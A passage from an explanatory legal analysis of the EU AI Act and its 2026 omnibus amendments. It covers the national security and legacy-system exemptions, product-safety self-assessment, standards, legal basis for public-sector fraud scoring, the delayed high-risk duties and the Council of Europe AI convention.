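| It exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes | An intelligence service's program for ranking suspects | The European Convention on Human Rights and the national constitution; EU data protection law and the Charter if the state makes companies supply the data |
| It keeps police, migration and border systems off the public register | A tool that rates the risk posed by visa applicants | Most of the Act's other duties, once they apply; the right to see one's own data under the police data directive or the GDPR, with restrictions |
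| It gives systems already in service more time | A benefits score introduced in 2026 | The Act's bans; the GDPR; the Charter |
| It covers only AI | A program that compares declared income with payroll records | The GDPR, including Article 22; the Charter; the duty to give reasons |

### How far does the national security exception reach?

The national security exception applies "regardless of the type of entity", according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. A private contractor that ranks suspects for an intelligence service is therefore exempt, like the service itself. But if the police use the same program against ordinary crime, the Act covers their use. The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou points out in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that a supplier that sells to both would need two versions of the program, one of which complies with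 the Act. A separate version for the intelligence service may not be worth the cost.

Vogiatzoglou also argues that the exception contradicts a 2020 Court of Justice judgment in a case brought by La Quadrature du Net. The Court held that a state acts outside EU law only if it protects national security by its own means. If it requires phone companies to keep or hand over data, EU law applies. The AI Act's exception has no such limit.

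The argument is more convincing for data protection than for the AI Act, because the Court was interpreting EU privacy law and lawmakers can generally give a new law a narrower scope. The judgment still helps people whose data came from a phone company, because the company's duty to supply it has to comply with EU data protection law and the Charter. People whose data the intelligence service intercepted directly have to rely on the European Convention on Human Rights and their national constitution.

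Governments may also stretch the term "national security". According to the Court, it concerns present or foreseeable serious threats to the basic structures of the state, such as terrorism. The general risk of crime is a matter of public security, which EU law covers. A benefits agency could hardly use national security to justify investigating overpaid rent, but critics fear that border authorities will try a similar argument.

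### What about police systems and older software?

Only the Commission and certain national authorities can consult the police and migration part of the EU database, which contains less information than the public part (Mir, 2024, *The AI Act from the Perspective of Administrative Law*).

Someone who suspects that the police have scored her can ask them for her data. National law may let the police refuse, for instance to protect an investigation, but she can then have the data protection authority check the processing on her behalf. A migration office generally has to answer her under the GDPR. Neither route helps a journalist or campaign group find out which systems exist, so a challenge like the one to SyRI is much harder if the register is secret.

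The exemption for older systems also covers unchanged copies sold later. In the recitals of the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council explain that the relevant date is when the first unit of a "type and model" came onto the market. If a supplier sells its fraud detector to one city in November 2027, it can sell unchanged copies to other cities in 2029, and none of them has to comply until August 2030. A bank that uses an unchanged credit-scoring system has no final deadline.

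AI components in the EU's own large border and migration databases have even longer to comply. Those that enter service before 2 August 2027 have until the end of 2030. Mir suspects that lawmakers wanted to let authorities recover the large sums they had already invested. That may make financial sense, but the people in those databases include asylum seekers, who are often poorly placed to challenge a mistake.

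### What if the program is too simple to count as AI?

Recital 12 of the AI Act excludes programs based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". A program can still count as AI under the Act without learning from data. Mir notes that the Act's definition includes advanced expert systems, which apply human knowledge to reach conclusions. But a program that stops a payment whenever declared income differs from payroll records by more than €200 is probably not AI.

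Simple programs can do a lot of harm. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated many of its false debts by spreading a person's annual income evenly over the year, which takes only basic arithmetic. Under EU law, a person with such a debt could use the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, have wrong data corrected and demand reasons, but could not rely on the AI Act's requirements for testing, human oversight or a fundamental rights impact assessment.

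National lawmakers can fill this gap. They may have more freedom to regulate simple programs than low-risk AI. Mir calls the AI Act a "regulatory shield" because member states generally cannot impose further restrictions on companies that develop low-risk AI. Member states can still set stricter rules for their own authorities' use of it.

### Why do critics object to treating AI as a product?

Lawmakers modelled much of the AI Act on EU safety rules for products such as lifts and toys. A manufacturer checks its product against the legal requirements, declares that it complies and attaches the CE mark. Most providers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III will do the same without needing an authority's approval first, though market surveillance authorities can intervene later.

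Self-assessment is a greater problem for a fraud score than for a lift. People notice when a lift gets stuck, but a family that repays money it never owed may not know that anything went wrong. A public authority that orders custom-made software may count as its provider and have to assess the software itself. Each member state decides whether its authorities can be fined for breaking the Act.

Another objection is that writing technical standards involves choices about rights. The Act requires oversight to be "effective" and data to be "sufficiently representative", and standards bodies are supposed to turn these phrases into criteria a provider can test. Suppose a standard allowed a system to wrongly flag disabled people up to 1.2 times as often as others. An engineer could apply it easily, but the committee would have decided how much unequal treatment disabled people must accept, a decision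 that normally belongs to parliaments and courts.

Civil society groups can take part in standard-setting, though a small charity may struggle to send an expert to years of technical meetings. Following a standard creates a presumption of compliance only with the AI Act, so a judge could still find the ratio of 1.2 unlawful under non-discrimination law. In practice, though, officials may stop looking for discrimination once the system has passed.

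The Act's approach to risk raises a similar problem. Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks until those that remain are "acceptable", and the provider makes that judgement first. Under Article 52(1) of the Charter, an authority has to show that its interference with a right is necessary and proportionate. A provider might consider it acceptable to flag 1% of honest claimants wrongly. A court would also ask whether the agency could have found the overpayments without scoring everyone, which the error rate doesn't show.

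Mir adds that the Act is "nothing close to a Bill of Rights" and leaves many questions of administrative law unanswered. It does not settle what legal basis an automated decision needs, whether software may exercise discretion, or whether an official must review a decision before the person affected goes to court. EU lawmakers could have answered these questions at least for the EU's own administration.

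The European Parliament wanted to go further and in 2023 proposed general principles for all AI systems, including human agency and oversight, and privacy and data governance. These closely followed the 2019 Guidelines. Mir considers the principles reasonable but understands why lawmakers dropped them, since countries could have used such broad wording to justify all kinds of restrictions on AI from elsewhere in the EU.

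### What can defenders of the Act reply?

The main advantage of product-safety law is that its duties apply before anyone is harmed. A person normally goes to court after an authority has violated her rights, and by then she may have lost her flat. In *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance*, Pavlidis (2026) argues that fundamental rights work as legal thresholds throughout an AI system's life. Providers must look for foreseeable risks to rights, including risks from misuse. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, as well as deaths and serious damage to property.

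The Act also applies to companies that the Charter generally does not bind directly. A claimant would struggle to rely on the Charter against a software company in California, but that company has duties under the AI Act if it sells a high-risk system in the EU or if people there use the system's output.

Outside its bans, the Act mostly lets a provider reduce a risk and carry on, so "thresholds" may be too strong a word. Marion Ho-Dac, a law professor at Artois University, examines this mixture of product safety and human rights in an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Ho-Dac on The EU AI Act* (2026). She focuses on the Act's new concept of a risk of harm to fundamental rights, which she thinks could lead to a "human rights risk-based approach", and proposes ways to put that approach into practice. This is difficult because engineers usually treat risk as a matter of degree, while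 a court eventually has to decide whether an authority violated someone's right.

Despite his criticisms, Mir concludes that the Act is a remarkable step forward. Its duties for deployers apply even if a caseworker makes the final decision. They also cover actions that are not formal decisions, such as refusing to send an ambulance. Member states may add safeguards for their own authorities, so a parliament could prohibit machine learning where a statute already fixes the criteria for a benefit.

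### What if a compliant system has no sufficient basis in law?

Suppose the housing benefit office buys a much better fraud detector than the one in the earlier example. It wrongly flags single parents no more often than anyone else. Caseworkers have 20 minutes per file and catch nearly all the planted errors. The provider has met every technical requirement and attached the CE mark.

Every month, the software combines the tax returns, housing records and water use of all 20,000 households. The office relies on a statute that says only that it "may verify the information applicants provide".

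The office is probably acting unlawfully. The GDPR and the Charter both require a basis in law, and a power to check an applicant's statements hardly covers a monthly search of the water bills of people nobody suspects. The courts in The Hague and Karlsruhe rejected far more detailed laws.

The AI Act's technical requirements would not reveal this problem. The provider must document where its training data came from, but need not check whether each customer's statute permits the system. The six elements of a fundamental rights impact assessment do not include the legal basis either. A city councillor might take the CE mark as proof that the office may use the software.

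The Act has one remedy for such cases, in Article 82. If a market surveillance authority finds that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still poses a risk to fundamental rights, it must require the provider or deployer to remove the risk. The authority would have to notice the problem first, and its staff may know more about testing products than about benefits law. A data protection authority is better placed to act. Austria's banned the jobseeker system in 2020 for lack of a legal basis, although a court eventually disagreed.

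The Act would still help the households indirectly. They would learn from the public register and the notice sent to each of them that the software exists, and could then challenge it under the GDPR. The Act would also be more useful than the GDPR if parliament had passed a precise statute but the model was badly biased. The GDPR would offer fairly general principles, while the Act would require the provider to look for the bias before selling the system. Product-safety rules can establish how well a system works and whom it fails, but not whether the state is entitled to use it.

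### Was the EU right to postpone the high-risk duties?

Lawmakers postponed the duties because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Companies would have had to guess what the requirements meant and perhaps redesign their systems when the standards arrived.

They also wanted legal certainty. The Commission had proposed to let the start date depend on when standards and other support became available, with a final deadline. The adopted law sets fixed dates instead, which are easier to plan for. But companies and authorities could not be sure until late July 2026 that the August deadline would not apply. In comments collected by the Council of the European Union (2026), Finland had warned that adding matters such as new bans could delay the law until shortly before the August deadline.

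Missing standards are a better reason to delay providers' duties than those of public authorities. An agency does not need a technical standard to give its caseworkers enough time or tell people that it scores them. But it needs the provider's instructions to carry out some of its duties, so delaying only the provider's duties would have been difficult. Lawmakers could still have kept the original date for duties that do not depend on the provider, such as telling people about the system.

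The EDPB and EDPS accepted the reasons for the delay but worried about its effect on fundamental rights while the technology was changing quickly. Mondaq reports that they asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original timetable for some duties. Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* points out that the delay also extends the exemption for older systems, which now covers systems introduced up to December 2027 rather than August 2026.

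Civil society groups were more critical. In *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026), EDRi complains that the Commission produced no proper impact assessment and listened mainly to industry. It also argues that powerful companies will learn from the delay to wait until a rule is about to apply and then call it too difficult. The first complaint is hard to dismiss because lawmakers justified the delay partly by the cost of keeping the original date. Without a proper assessment, outsiders cannot easily compare that cost with the harm to people who go unprotected for longer.

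The final text met some of the objections.

| Issue | Proposal or concern | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that providers consider not high-risk | The Commission wanted to end their registration; the EDPB and EDPS strongly objected | Registration stays, with less information |
| AI literacy | The EDPB and EDPS wanted organisations to remain responsible for their staff's knowledge | Organisations must support it but need not guarantee any particular level |
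| Marking AI-generated content | The Commission proposed giving existing systems until February 2027 | They have until 2 December 2026 |
| AI used by EU institutions | The EDPS feared that the Commission's AI Office would interfere with his independent supervision | These systems stay under the EDPS |
| High-risk duties | The EDPB and EDPS asked whether some could start on time | Lawmakers postponed the requirements for systems and the duties of providers and deployers |

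Keeping the register matters most for public authorities. DLA Piper's *Navigating Simplification Without Sacrificing Safeguards* (2026) reports that the EDPB and EDPS expected only marginal savings from ending registration, and feared that providers would classify their own systems too optimistically without it. A supplier that wrongly describes a fraud score as a minor administrative tool must still enter that claim in a public database, where a rival or journalist can question it.

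### What does the Council of Europe's AI convention add?

The Council of Europe adopted a separate treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law in May 2024. It covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. Countries that join must ensure that people can get enough information to contest decisions made or substantially influenced by AI, and can complain to a competent authority. These countries must also assess risks to human rights and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

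The convention depends less on lists than the AI Act does. Its rules on remedies cover any AI system that could significantly affect human rights, whether or not the system is listed in Annex III. But the convention leaves countries a lot of freedom in how they carry out these duties, and it creates no court where individuals could complain. Like the AI Act, it excludes activities that protect national security.

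The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). It will carry out the convention exclusively through the AI Act and other EU law (Council of the European Union, *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080*, 2026), so a benefits agency gets no new procedures to follow. Once the convention is in force, it will bind the EU and its member states, and judges could use it to interpret unclear provisions of the AI Act. It would also make it harder for the EU to justify removing people's remedies in a future omnibus.

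The Council of Europe's AI treaty is not in force yet. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* explains that five parties must ratify it, including three members of the Council of Europe. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, but only the EU, which is not a member of the Council of Europe, has ratified it. No further ratification appears to have followed as of early December 2026.
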